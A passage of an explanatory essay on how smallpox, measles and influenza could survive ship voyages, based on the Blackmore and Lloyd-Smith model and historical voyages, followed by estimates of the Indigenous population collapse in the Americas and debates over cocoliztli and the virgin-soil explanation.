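1. The ship leaves port with one exposed person. Everyone else is either susceptible or already immune.
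2. Infectious people infect susceptible ones at random, at a rate that depends on the disease and the crowding.
3. Each newly infected person moves from exposed to infectious to recovered.
4. The outbreak ends when nobody is exposed or infectious.

Because chance plays a large part, the computer simulates the voyage many times. The introduction risk is the share of runs in which at least one person is still exposed or infectious when the ship arrives. Most patients stay ill for close to the average time, but a few stay ill much longer, and one such case can be enough to carry a disease ashore.

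The spread depends mainly on the reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one patient would infect if everybody else were susceptible. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith first tried different values of R0 for an imaginary virus on an imaginary ship with 100 susceptible people. People who catch the virus are infected but not yet infectious for an average of five days, then infectious for an average of five more.

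| R0 | Usual course of the outbreak | Introduction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Only the first patient has the disease, for about 10 days | 50% on a 10-day voyage, 25% on a 17-day voyage |
| 2 | It dies out early or continues through many rounds of infection | Drops at first, then stays roughly level until about day 60 |
| 8 | It reaches nearly everyone and ends after 35 to 55 days | At least 95% up to day 33, then falls steeply |

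The typical outbreak lasts longest when each patient infects about two others (an R0 of about 2). The rounds of infection then go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If each patient infects eight others, the rounds go 1, 8, 64, and by the next round hardly anyone is left to infect. A round takes about eight days with this virus, so the slower outbreak lasts several weeks longer.

A slow outbreak is also more likely to fail at the start, because the first patient may happen to infect nobody. A standard formula gives the chance x that an outbreak dies out by bad luck while almost everyone is still susceptible:

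x = (1 + R0 × (1 − x) ÷ 3)⁻³

The 3 is in the formula because Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith model the infectious period as three consecutive stages. With R0 = 2 the formula gives x ≈ 0.33, so about a third of outbreaks fail early, compared with only about 2% when R0 = 8. Very contagious diseases are therefore the most likely to survive a voyage of up to 33 days, but on voyages of 40 days or more, a virus with an R0 of 2 is more likely to survive than a very contagious one. When R0 is 1, half of outbreaks end within 14 days, though a few last 150 days or more.

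### Immunity and crowding

Many people on a real ship had already had smallpox or measles and could not catch it again. How far the disease spread therefore depended on the effective reproduction number, which is R0 multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible. If R0 is 10 and only 5% of those on board are susceptible, each patient infects 0.5 people on average, and the outbreak probably dies out.

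Having more susceptible people aboard helps an infection last through a voyage, even when the effective reproduction number stays the same. Once the reproduction number is clearly above 1, each tenfold increase in susceptible people adds roughly the same number of days to a typical outbreak.

It is less clear how much faster diseases spread on crowded ships. Dudley thought that infectious material on a warship became dense enough to "saturate the ship", which would mean that every extra sailor made things worse for all the others. J. H. Cumpston, an Australian quarantine director, studied smallpox on ships bound for Australia between 1850 and 1908 and found that it mostly passed between relatives, close colleagues and people who shared cabins. In that case the size of the ship would hardly matter. For their estimates of real voyages, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith chose a middle course, in which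 R0 grows with the square root of the number of people:

R0 on a ship = R0 on land × √(people on board ÷ 100)

A ship with 100 people then has the same R0 as a town, and a ship with 400 has twice that. Typical textbook values for R0 on land are 15 for measles and 5 for smallpox. With 5% of people susceptible, the effective reproduction number on a ship with 443 people is about 1.6 for measles and 0.5 for smallpox. Measles can keep spreading on such a ship, while smallpox can persist only through a few long-lasting cases.

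Smallpox cases last longer than those of measles or influenza. Patients are infected for an average of 12 days before they become infectious, and they stay infectious for another 17.5. Blackmore gives 12 and 8 days for measles, and the periods for influenza are only two and three days. On a nearly empty ship, where there is hardly anyone to infect, smallpox is therefore the most likely of the three to survive the crossing.

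Some ships were far more crowded than any town. In 1801 the 202-ton *Nancy* sailed from Sligo in Ireland to New York with 417 passengers. Typhus and dysentery broke out soon after departure. Ninety people died during the 77-day passage, and another 180 were sick when the ship arrived.

### Estimates for real voyages

Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith applied the model to eight historical voyages. The percentages below are the introduction risks if exactly one infected person was on board at departure and 5% of those aboard were susceptible.

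| Ship | Purpose | Days | People | Measles | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Santa María*, 1492 | Exploration | 35 | 41 | 24.2% | 23.5% |
| *Matthew*, 1497 | Exploration | 54 | 20 | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| *Sea Venture*, 1609 | Emigration | 53 | 150 | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| *Mayflower*, 1620 | Emigration | 66 | 127 | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| *Diana*, 1778 | Slave trade | 41 | 443 | 66.7% | 34.5% |
| *Empress of China*, 1784 | Trade | 184 | 34 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
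| *America*, 1832 | Convict transport | 180 | 175 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Boonah*, 1918 | Troop transport | 17 | 1,095 | 90.5% | 82.3% |

If someone had boarded Columbus's *Santa María* with measles or smallpox, the disease would have had about a 24% chance of reaching the Bahamas. If 5% of the 41 people aboard were susceptible, only two could have caught it, so that chance depends on one or two drawn-out cases. On the *Diana*, which took enslaved people from West Africa to Curaçao, the chance of the disease arriving was 67% for measles and 35% for smallpox. Almost any outbreak on the *Empress of China* would have ended during its 184-day voyage from New York to Macao. On the troopship *Boonah*, which crossed from South Africa to Australia in 17 days, the chance was 91% for measles and 82% for smallpox.

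The 5% assumption is the weakest part of these estimates. It may suit professional sailors. In Nautilus' *How Disease Really Spread in the Americas* (2024), the environmental historian John McNeill points out that sailors moved constantly between port cities full of infections, so few had escaped the common diseases. Emigrants from isolated villages were more vulnerable, and ships with many children would have had a still higher share of susceptible passengers.

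The assumption that 5% of people on board are susceptible can be far off for influenza. The model gives the *Boonah* a 0.5% risk of bringing influenza to Australia, but the real ship had an outbreak of the 1918 influenza on board. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the 1918 strain was new, so far more than 5% of the troops could catch it. The model's R0 for influenza on the *Boonah* is about 5, within the range of 4 to 11 that other researchers have estimated from the outbreak. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* uses records of 79 ships on overseas voyages in 1918–19 on which people caught influenza before or during the passage. At least 20 people fell ill on each of 22 of those ships.

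The estimated risks also depend on assumptions about crowding. In an earlier version of the model, in Blackmore's thesis, diseases spread faster on large ships. That version gave the *Diana* a 58% risk for smallpox instead of 35%, and the *Boonah* a 21% risk for influenza instead of 0.5%. The results for measles are much closer, at 64% and 67% for the *Diana*. In both versions, long voyages with few people carry almost no risk.

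Two voyages from Panama to San Francisco allow a rough check of the model. The steamer *Gold Hunter* arrived in 1851 after 29 days with 163 passengers, one of whom had smallpox. If one passenger had it at departure, the model gives a 42% chance of that outcome. On the sailing ship *Sir Charles Napier*, an outbreak of "measles, dysentery, and fever" killed 36 people. The last of them died on day 54 of a 90-day voyage, so the measles had probably died out well before the ship landed. The model gives measles only a 16% chance of lasting the whole voyage. Both results fit the model, but two voyages are only weak evidence for it.

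### Many voyages

A disease needed only one successful crossing to reach a new continent, and ships crossed the Atlantic again and again. Let p be the introduction risk and q the share of ships that leave port with one infected person on board. The chance that a given voyage brings the disease is p × q. If voyages are independent, the chance that at least one of n voyages brings it is:

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

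The *Santa María*'s smallpox figure of 0.235 can serve as p. Nobody knows q for the early Atlantic crossings, but if it was 1%, a single voyage had a 0.235% chance of bringing smallpox. The chance of at least one arrival would be about 21% after 100 voyages, 50% after about 295, and 90% after 1,000.

Larger ships raise both p and q. With more people on board, someone is more likely to have the disease at departure. If 1% of ships with 41 people leave with an infection, then at the same rate per person about 10% of ships with 443 people do. With the *Diana*'s smallpox risk of 0.345, 100 such voyages would give a 97% chance of at least one infected arrival, compared with 21% for 100 voyages like Columbus's. These figures are only an illustration, since the infection rate among people boarding in West Africa was surely different from the rate in Spain.

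Even hundreds of voyages may still be unlikely to carry an infection across an ocean if each one is long. *Complex traces* counts 885 emigrant voyages from the United Kingdom to South Australia between 1836 and 1885. If each had carried a measles risk below the 0.1% that the model gives for the convict ship *America*, with q still at 1%, the chance of measles arriving even once would have been under 1%. But many of these ships were faster than the *America*. For an 83-day voyage from Sydney to San Francisco with 142 passengers, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith estimate a 7.6% risk of introducing measles. With that risk and the same q, the chance of at least one arrival in 885 voyages would be 49%.

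In practice, infected ships would have left in clusters, since several would sail from the same port within a few months during an epidemic. An infected ship's arrival also didn't necessarily start an epidemic on land. Officials isolated the *Gold Hunter*'s patient as soon as the ship reached San Francisco, and a sick sailor on a thinly populated coast might recover before meeting anyone he could infect.

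### When the diseases arrived

In the historical record, the first epidemics came decades or centuries after the first European ships. McNeill's dates for the Americas as a whole come from Nautilus, and Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith collected the other dates.

| Place | First known arrival or major outbreak |
|---|---|
| Americas | Smallpox 1518, measles 1531–1532 |
| Australia | Smallpox 1788, measles 1850 |
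| California | Measles 1806, smallpox 1838 |
| Hawai'i | Smallpox 1853 |
| Easter Island | Smallpox 1863 |
| Fiji | Measles 1875 |
| Tonga | Measles 1893 |

Long voyages are a good explanation for why infections reached the Pacific so late. Measles apparently did not reach Australia until 1850, 62 years after British settlement began. Blackmore cites an earlier study which concluded that measles could get there only with both shorter voyages and more child emigrants. The date also fits the traffic into South Australia, where the two busiest years for emigrant ships were 1849 and 1850, though that could be a coincidence.

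The Atlantic needs a different explanation. Smallpox took 26 years to cause a big outbreak in the Americas, probably mainly because few ships set out with an infection on board. Most crews were small and made up of adults who had already had the disease. According to Nautilus, the viruses probably ran out of hosts at sea, but this explains only part of the delay. The risk of 24% on a voyage like Columbus's is high enough that smallpox should have crossed early if ships had often left Spain with it. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith also think the rate of infected departures probably mattered more on these routes than the details of transmission at sea.

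The model does not easily explain when smallpox reached Australia. The virus appeared there in 1788, the year the first British settlers landed after a voyage of many months, but the model's estimated risk for a 180-day voyage is only about 0.1%. Smallpox may have come from somewhere closer, or on a contaminated object instead of in a patient. Related viruses can survive on surfaces for weeks. The World Health Organization traced only a small minority of outbreaks to objects during its campaign to eradicate smallpox, but one contaminated object would have been enough to start an outbreak on a continent with no immunity. After 1788, smallpox did not arrive again until 1829.

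An infection that arrived by ship did not always persist. Eighteenth-century Boston was a busy port, yet decades passed between its smallpox outbreaks, while the much larger city of London had cases every year from the start of its records in 1664. In smaller colonial towns, the virus died out and returned only when ships brought it back. People there who had grown up since the last outbreak had no immunity, so each return could be severe.

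### The slave trade as a disease route

Slave ships combined almost everything that raises the risk of introducing an infection. They carried hundreds of people packed tightly below deck and crossed the Atlantic in about six weeks. Traders forced millions of people across the ocean, about 250,000 of them to New Spain, the Spanish colony that included Mexico.

DNA from Mexico City provides some physical evidence of viruses that probably came this way. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues, 2021) examined the remains of 21 people from a colonial hospital's burial ground and five from a chapel. Many of the hospital's dead lay in mass graves, which suggests an epidemic, and the researchers picked people whose teeth or bones suggested African ancestry. They recovered a hepatitis B genome from one person and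 parvovirus B19 genomes from three others. Parvovirus B19 causes a rash and sometimes severe anaemia. All four genomes resembled African strains.

The three infected people from the hospital had African ancestry. Tooth enamel forms in childhood, and in two of them it had a chemical signature that matches West Africa. Bone is renewed throughout life, and theirs had a signature closer to that of the Mexico City region, so they had probably grown up in Africa and spent their last years in Mexico. The infected person from the chapel was Indigenous, so a parvovirus of apparently African type was already spreading between the two groups.

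Even so, the link to the slave trade isn't proven. Pimenoff and Houldcroft (2021) note in *How infectious diseases arrived in the colonial Americas* that the conclusions are based on four people and that nobody knows the earlier global range of these strains. Other researchers have found the same type of parvovirus in soldiers from northern Europe who died in the Second World War. Guzmán-Solís and colleagues can't tell whether the Africans caught their infections in Africa, on the ship or in Mexico, or whether the viruses killed them.

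Neither virus is closely comparable to smallpox or measles. Hepatitis B can stay in the body for years, so a carrier can take it across any ocean without infecting anyone on the way. The genomes support the idea that the slave trade spread viruses in general, but they don't show that a short-lived infection survived the crossing. Measles would be very hard to find in old bones because it is an RNA virus.

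Guzmán-Solís and colleagues suggest that the parvovirus may have caused some of the cases that Spanish writers called measles. Doctors have confused the two even in modern times, because both cause a similar rash and fever. The researchers mention an outbreak in 1531, when measles is supposed to have first reached the Americas. They still accept that measles played a large part in the colonial epidemics, for which the written evidence is strong.

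*Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* reports that slave ships probably also brought *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria, from Africa. A milder species, *Plasmodium vivax*, seems to have come from Europe with the conquest. The model of Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith doesn't apply to malaria, because mosquitoes spread it. It also doesn't apply to yellow fever, cholera and plague, which don't spread mainly through coughs and close contact.

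### What steam changed

The best data on the change from sail to steam come from San Francisco during the gold rush. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith used reconstructed lists of ships that arrived between June 1850 and June 1852. The median sailing ship from Panama took 63 days and carried 53 passengers, while the median steamer took 20 days and carried 196. In those two years, 116 steamers arrived from Panama, carrying up to 1,050 passengers each.

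In the model, smallpox that is on board at departure has a 6% chance of arriving on a sailing ship that took 90 days with 211 passengers, and a 75% chance on a steamer that took 18 days with 420 passengers. If 1% of ships left Panama with a case on board, the chance of smallpox arriving at least once would be 6% over 116 voyages like the sailing ship's and 58% over 116 like the steamer's.

Steam didn't shorten every route. The median steamer from New York to San Francisco took 180 days, compared with 156 for sailing ships, and one steamer ran aground on the way. Passengers saved time by taking one steamer to Panama, crossing the isthmus and boarding another on the Pacific side. According to the University of Oxford's *Crossing continents*, this cut the trip from about four months to less than one.

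Steamships came too late to explain the first epidemics in the Americas, but they probably helped bring measles and smallpox to Pacific islands that had not yet had them. They also gave influenza a realistic chance of crossing oceans, which matters for deciding whether to attribute the 1918 pandemic to steamships.

### The ship, the passengers and the purpose

Smallpox and measles could not have crossed the Atlantic without ships, but ships with fewer than three masts could have carried them. Norse sailors had reached Greenland by the tenth century, and geneticists have recovered parvovirus B19 from a Norse burial there. The ships of Columbus's time made the Atlantic crossing routine. They were fast enough to reach the Caribbean with some infections still alive, but usually too slow to carry measles or smallpox to Australia or China.

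On voyages of similar length, the risk of carrying an infection across rose with the number of passengers. The *Matthew* and the *Sea Venture* both took about 54 days to cross the Atlantic, the *Matthew* with 20 people and the *Sea Venture* with 150. The measles risk was 2% for the *Matthew* and 32% for the *Sea Venture*, and the smallpox risk was 4% and 16%. Two ships that left Hong Kong for San Francisco in 1852 differed even more in passenger numbers. The *Catalpa* took 60 days with cargo and one passenger, while the *Iowa* took 54 days with 377 passengers, probably Chinese migrants on their way to the goldfields. The model gives the *Iowa* a 61% risk for measles and 22% for smallpox. The *Catalpa*'s passenger could have infected only the crew, whom Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith leave out because the arrival lists rarely counted them.

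The purpose of a voyage determined most of the model's inputs, although the model has no separate term for it. Slave traders, colonial governments and employers of migrant labour decided how many people to put on a ship, how closely to pack them, and how often to send another ship. They also decided who travelled, and therefore how many of those aboard could catch a disease. Guzmán-Solís and colleagues attribute the infections that arrived on slave ships to the brutal conditions that traders and colonisers imposed, not to the Africans who carried the infections.

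The ship itself contributed more to smallpox reaching the early Caribbean than these contrasts suggest. The small *Santa María* had a smallpox risk of 24%, compared with 35% for the *Diana*, which carried more than ten times as many people. Once Spain sent ships every year, smallpox would probably have arrived eventually even if they had carried only explorers and merchants. Colonisation and the slave trade made it arrive sooner and return more often.

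## How many people died in the Americas, and from what

The Indigenous population of the Americas fell from perhaps 60 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600, which would have been a loss of close to 10% of the world's people. But many scholars have estimated the 1492 population at nearer 40 million, which would make the loss well under 10%. The causes are also disputed, though historians agree that infections from Europe and Africa played a decisive part. War, slavery and hunger also killed people and made the infections deadlier.

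### Counting people before the first census

Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519. The surviving tribute records begin in the late 1540s, and officials took no comprehensive census until 1568. By then smallpox and cocoliztli had passed through, so historians have to estimate the earlier population indirectly. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) reviews 82 studies that did this and describes where each method can fail.

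Tribute records list the goods that communities paid to their rulers. To estimate population from them, a historian has to assume how much each household paid, how many people lived in it, and how many people paid nothing. A hypothetical province that paid 20,000 cotton cloaks a year would have had 45,000 people if each household owed two cloaks and had 4.5 members. It would have had 180,000 if each household owed one cloak and had six members, and a third of the population was exempt. Real estimates vary even more. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook calculated from tribute that central Mexico had 25.3 million people in 1519. Zambardino examined the uncertainties in their method and concluded that the figure could be anywhere from 2.2 to 28 million.

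Estimates based on eyewitness reports differ just as much. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas wrote that 4 million people lived on Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Scholars using his report have estimated anywhere from 60,000 to 8 million. The historian David Henige criticised the highest figure because it depended on a doubtful ratio of workers to total population, an assumed rate of decline between 1492 and 1496, and a disputed tribute count. Most estimates for the whole Caribbean are now between 300,000 and 500,000.

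Colonial censuses are more reliable, but they came too late to count the original population. In the early and mid-twentieth century, scholars such as Alfred Kroeber and Ángel Rosenblat treated later counts as a fair guide to its size and arrived at very low totals.

Other scholars start from the survivors and correct for the people who had already died:

population before = survivors ÷ (1 − share lost)

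The result depends heavily on the share of people assumed to have died. One million survivors imply an original population of 10 million if 90% died, and 20 million if 95% died. Henry Dobyns took such ratios from the Valley of Mexico, applied them more widely, and estimated that up to 52 million people had lived in central Mexico alone. Using the result to calculate what share of the population died would also be circular, because the method already assumes that share.

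Archaeologists can estimate a population without colonial documents by counting houses, pottery or patches of soil that farmers enriched. They must also judge how many of the houses had people living in them at the same time, and whether a well-studied valley is typical of similar land elsewhere. For Amazonia, estimates made this way range from 5 to 20 million people. Nobody knows how far the enriched soils extend or how much of them people were still farming in 1492.

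### Pooling 119 estimates

Koch's team collected the published estimates for seven regions.

| Region | Estimates | Range (millions) | Usual or recent figure (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 18 | 0.06 to 8 for Hispaniola | 0.3–0.5 |
| Mexico | 17 | under 3 to over 52 | about 20 |
| Central America | 23 | 0.8–13.5 | 4.75–6 |
| Inca lands and Colombia | 26 | 4.1–43.8 | about 20 |
| Amazonia | 20 | 1–20 | 8–20 |
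| United States and Canada | 9 | 0.9–18 | 2.8–5.7 |
| Rest of South America | 6 | 1.2–3.1 | no single figure |

They then added the regions together in every possible combination. If one region had estimates of 1, 2 and 9 million and another had 3 and 5 million, the six totals would be 4, 5, 6, 7, 12 and 14 million, with a median of 6.5 million. With seven regions and 119 estimates, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations. Koch and colleagues estimated 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. A second method, which draws combinations at random, gave 64.1 million.

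Mexico and the Inca lands account for roughly two-thirds of the total. They also have the richest colonial records, so the estimate depends heavily on tribute lists and censuses and on the assumptions needed to interpret them.

The pooling has two weaknesses. The researchers included every study without judging its quality, so an outdated guess has the same weight as a recent excavation. They also treated errors in different regions as independent, although the same scholars tend to be low or high in many regions. Rosenblat's figures are at or near the bottom of the range in most regions, and Dobyns's are at the top in several. If one of them was right about how to read the sources, he was probably right across the continent. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the range of 44.8 to 78.2 million, which mainly measures how much scholars disagree.

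### From population loss to deaths

To find the loss, Koch's team needed a population for the end of the period as well. They found only seven regional estimates for 1600 to 1650, and none for Amazonia. So they used the median of five published totals for the whole of the Americas in 1600, which was 6 million, and subtracted it:

60.5 million − 6 million = 54.5 million

A fall from 60.5 million people to about 6 million in 1600 is a loss of 90%. For the middle half of the estimates of the starting population, the loss is between 39.0 and 72.4 million, or 87 to 92%. The range of percentages is narrow because every calculation uses the same population for 1600. Other published totals for the seventeenth century go as high as 14.4 million. With that many survivors, the loss from 60.5 million would be about 46 million, or 76%.

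The paper's conclusion rounds the deaths to 55 million. *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*, an article by the same researchers in The World, puts them at 56 million. The article doesn't explain the difference, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

These numbers measure how much the population fell, not how many people died. Suppose an epidemic kills 300 people in a town of 1,000, the town then gains 100 people through births, and a second epidemic kills 240. The epidemics have killed 540 people, but the population has fallen by only 440. The fall can also be larger than the number of extra deaths, because birth rates dropped in many places after the conquest, and a population that has fewer children shrinks even if no more people die than usual. Nobody has records of births and deaths for most of the continent, so researchers have to use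 the fall in population in place of a death toll.

### Lower figures and the 10% threshold

For decades the most common estimate of the population of the Americas in 1492 was 40 or 41 million. It goes back to a literature review that Colin Clark published in 1967, and several later authors reused it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Two reconstructions of past land use that Koch and colleagues compare with their own work also start from about 41 million. The population falls by 65% to 14.2 million in one and by 76% to 9.7 million in the other.

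Calculating the share of humanity that died requires an estimate of the world's population, which is also uncertain. Steinhardt's notes put 26 million deaths at 5.2% of the world's people in 1492, which implies a total of 500 million. The World puts 56 million deaths at "around 10 percent", which implies about 560 million.

| Case | People in 1492 | Loss by 1600 | Share of 500 million | Share of 560 million |
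|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 65% fall | 41.1 million | 26.9 million | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Low, 76% fall | 41.2 million | 31.5 million | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Central | 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| High | 78.2 million | 72.4 million | 14.5% | 12.9% |

In the high case, deaths exceed 10% of the world's population whether that population was 500 million or 560 million, and in the low cases they fall short of 10% with either total. In the central case, they exceed 10% only if the world had fewer than 545 million people in 1492, and historians don't know the population precisely enough to tell whether it did.

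In the low cases, the size of the original population matters more than the death rate. If only 41 million people lived in the Americas, the deaths of all of them would have been 8.2% of 500 million. The loss can reach 10% only if the older figure for 1492 is too low. Recent research gives some support for a higher figure. Estimates for Amazonia have risen, and archaeologists now put the population of the United States and Canada at 2.8 to 5.7 million, compared with 0.9 to 2.4 million in older counts of individual tribes. But these revisions add perhaps 10 to 20 million people at most, and estimates for the two largest regions still depend mainly on colonial documents.

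The extreme estimates are much further apart. Dobyns's starting population of 112 million would make the loss about a fifth of humanity. Rosenblat's figures imply a starting population of about 13 million and a loss of 7 million, or 1.5% of humanity. Few specialists would now defend either estimate.

The World describes the Great Dying as the largest loss of life in history relative to world population. This conflicts with Steinhardt's figures, in which the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian each killed a larger share, and did so within about a decade, whereas the Great Dying took a century.

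### The largest epidemics

Many epidemics, most of them regional, together caused the fall in population. The death tolls for Mexico below come from *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002), and the death rates for the Inca lands come from Koch and colleagues.

| Epidemic | Dates | Deaths | Share of 500 million | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1519–1520 | 5–8 million | 1.0–1.6% | Smallpox |
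| Inca lands | Late 1520s | 30–50% of the population | Unknown | Smallpox |
| Mexico | 1545–1548 | 5–15 million | 1.0–3.0% | Cocoliztli, cause uncertain |
| Mexico | 1576–1578 | 2–2.5 million | 0.4–0.5% | Cocoliztli, cause uncertain |
| Inca lands | 1585–1591 | 30–60% of the population | Unknown | Smallpox and measles |

If these figures are right, the two Mexican epidemics in Steinhardt's draft table, smallpox in 1519–1520 and cocoliztli in 1545–1548, each killed at least 1% of the world's people within ten years. The cocoliztli of 1576 killed about half of the people left in Mexico, but Mexico's population was by then too small for the toll to reach 1% of humanity.

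The first smallpox epidemic in the Andes could be grouped with the two Mexican ones. If it killed 30 to 50% of the 9 million people in Peru and Bolivia, 2.7 to 4.5 million died, or up to just under 1% of the world's population. If it killed the same share of 20 million people across the whole region, 6 to 10 million died, or up to 2%. The lower estimate seems safer, since parts of coastal Peru lost only about 10% of their people at first.

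These death tolls depend on the starting populations, which are disputed. An epidemic that kills 30 to 50% of people can cause 5 million deaths only in a population of at least 10 to 17 million. A population that large is plausible for Mexico, but the lowest estimates are 4.5 to 6 million. If those are right, neither epidemic killed 1% of humanity.

The top of the range for 1545, 15 million deaths, looks too high for a different reason. Acuna-Soto and colleagues write that the epidemic killed up to 80% of the native population. If 15 million deaths were 80%, nearly 19 million people were alive in 1545, a generation after smallpox killed 5 to 8 million. Mexico would then have had about 25 million people before the smallpox, as Borah and Cook believed. If it had 17 million, as the geographer William Denevan estimated from earlier studies, 9 to 12 million survived the smallpox, and a death rate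 of 80% in 1545 would have killed 7 to 10 million. Steinhardt's figure of 9 million falls in that range.

The historian Francis Brooks doubts that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 was a catastrophe. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, quotes his conclusion that it was "a mild attack of smallpox" of the kind that Europe experienced at the time. Brooks compared five key sources and attributed the reports of mass death to a myth that Franciscan friars had spread. Koch's team cites McCaa's work for the opposite view, that 30 to 50% of Mexicans died. McCaa explains that the dispute matters beyond Mexico because this is the best-documented first epidemic in the Americas, so if historians are wrong about it, their accounts of the others are also in doubt.

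### What cocoliztli was

Cocoliztli, the deadliest epidemic in the table, may have originated in Mexico rather than overseas. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that it was a haemorrhagic fever, an illness with severe bleeding, caused by a virus that already lived in Mexican rodents. They rely partly on Francisco Hernández, the chief physician of New Spain, who saw patients in 1576. He described high fever, a black tongue, swellings behind the ears, and bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth. Patients often died within three or four days. The researchers say no European or African disease known in Mexico at the time fits this description.

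They also point to where the epidemics struck. Both hit the highland valleys and largely spared the warm coasts, while a virus that had come by sea should have affected the coasts as well. Tree rings show that both happened during the worst drought in north-central Mexico for 600 years. The researchers propose that the drought led to an epidemic as follows:

1. Rodents crowded around the little food and water that remained, and the virus spread among them.
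2. When rain returned, the rodents multiplied and moved into fields and houses.
3. People breathed in dust from the droppings and fell ill.

Something similar happened in the southwestern United States in 1993. After a drought ended, deer mice became ten times as common and passed a hantavirus to people. The 1545 epidemic also began during a short wet spell. But nine of ten smaller cocoliztli epidemics between 1559 and 1642 began in years with dry months. This fits a link with drought, but not the idea that returning rain sets off the outbreak. Nobody has identified the virus proposed as the cause of cocoliztli.

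The main rival explanation is *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid. The review *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* reports that Vågene and colleagues (2018) recovered *Salmonella* DNA from teeth in a Mexican cemetery that historical documents connect with the epidemic of 1545–1550. European finds suggest that ships could have brought the bacterium. It was present in the 13th-century skeleton of a young Norwegian woman, and *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica Demonstrates Genomic Stability* reports that she probably died of the infection. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports the same lineage in a man who fought for the Spanish crown. He lived a century after the Mexican epidemic, so his infection is evidence of contact across the Atlantic but not of which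 way the bacterium travelled.

The *Salmonella* finding is strong evidence that some people in the cemetery had the infection when they died, but much weaker evidence that it killed millions. Hantaviruses and similar rodent viruses have genomes made of RNA, which a search for ancient DNA would miss. Hernández's description of rapid death with heavy bleeding also fits poorly with typhoid-like fevers, which usually take weeks. But he was describing the 1576 epidemic, and the teeth come from the earlier one, so the two could have been different diseases with the same name. Guzmán-Solís and colleagues found no lethal bacteria in the remains they examined from Mexico City, including remains from a hospital whose doctors autopsied cocoliztli victims in 1576, and they still describe the cause as unknown.

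Even if the virus was native, the conquest may have made the epidemic worse. Under the *encomienda* system, the Spanish crown gave colonists the right to the labour of Indigenous communities. Acuna-Soto and colleagues describe the workers as virtual slaves who were hungry, badly clothed and exhausted. The workers were in the fields where infected rodents would have lived, which could explain why they died at a higher rate than Spaniards.

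### The virgin-soil explanation

In 1976 Alfred Crosby gave the name "virgin soil epidemics" to outbreaks among people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". The idea became the standard explanation for the deaths in the Americas. In *Virgin Soils Revisited*, Jones (2003) argues that many historians reduced Crosby's account to the statement that American Indians had "no immunity", although Crosby had stressed hunger, lack of nursing and the disorder of colonisation. Jones points out that "no immunity" can mean several things.

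There is only poor evidence that Europeans had inherited a resistance to these diseases that American Indians lacked. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for natural selection to make Europeans resistant. Jared Diamond drew attention to a study in India in which children with type A blood caught smallpox more often and died of it more often, but nearly all American Indians have type O. The immunologist Francis Black found that the Yanomami and other isolated peoples of the Amazon had normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines.

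Black suspected that genetic similarity made American Indians more vulnerable to disease. Their ancestors were a small group, so their immune systems vary less. Measles adapts to the person it infects, and it may do more harm if the next person's immune system is similar. Jones calls the theory plausible but speculative, and Koch and colleagues note that nobody has shown that these genetic differences made the epidemics more severe.

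"No immunity" can also mean that no one alive had caught the disease before. Most Europeans caught smallpox and measles as children, when parents could nurse them and the illness was often milder. In an American village, adults and children all fell ill at once, and few people were left to fetch water or harvest crops. This explanation doesn't depend on genetic differences, and Europeans suffered in the same way when they lacked exposure. Smallpox reached Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of its 50,000 people, or 36%, according to Jones, though Koch's team gives 20 to 25%. Smallpox killed about 30% of people in Japan in 735.

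Lack of exposure therefore explains how a single epidemic could kill a quarter or a third of a population that no foreign power had conquered. It doesn't explain deaths from every infection, because tuberculosis and pneumonia already existed in the Americas, and people can catch influenza and most bacterial infections repeatedly wherever they grew up.

### How a 30% death rate becomes a 90% fall

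Koch's team explains the size of the total loss by the number of diseases. At least eight major ones struck the Americas, including smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and malaria. If each killed 30% of the people who were left, the surviving share would be:

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058

That is a fall of about 94%. The calculation shows that new diseases could have caused a decline this large without any one of them being exceptionally deadly, but it assumes that every disease reached everyone and that the population never grew between epidemics.

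Growth makes a large difference. Suppose the eight epidemics came 12.5 years apart, so that they filled a century.

| Population growth between epidemics | Total fall after a century |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 0.5% a year | 91% |
| 1% a year | 84% |
| 2% a year | 58% |

These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a 90% fall required both epidemics that killed many people and something that stopped the survivors from replacing the dead. In most European regions, survivors of the Black Death still had their land, but in much of the Americas, colonists took the survivors' land and labour, and birth rates fell. Fresh epidemics every few years would also have slowed recovery by killing parents and young adults, so colonisation wasn't necessarily the only obstacle.

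### Slavery, hunger and war

Critics of the virgin-soil explanation object that it makes the deaths look like an accident of biology. An essay on the history website Bunk argues that the explanation blames invisible forces for deaths caused by deliberate warfare and theft. Jones is more moderate. He accepts that epidemics devastated American Indians, but thinks poverty, hunger and upheaval may explain how severe the epidemics were, as they do everywhere else.

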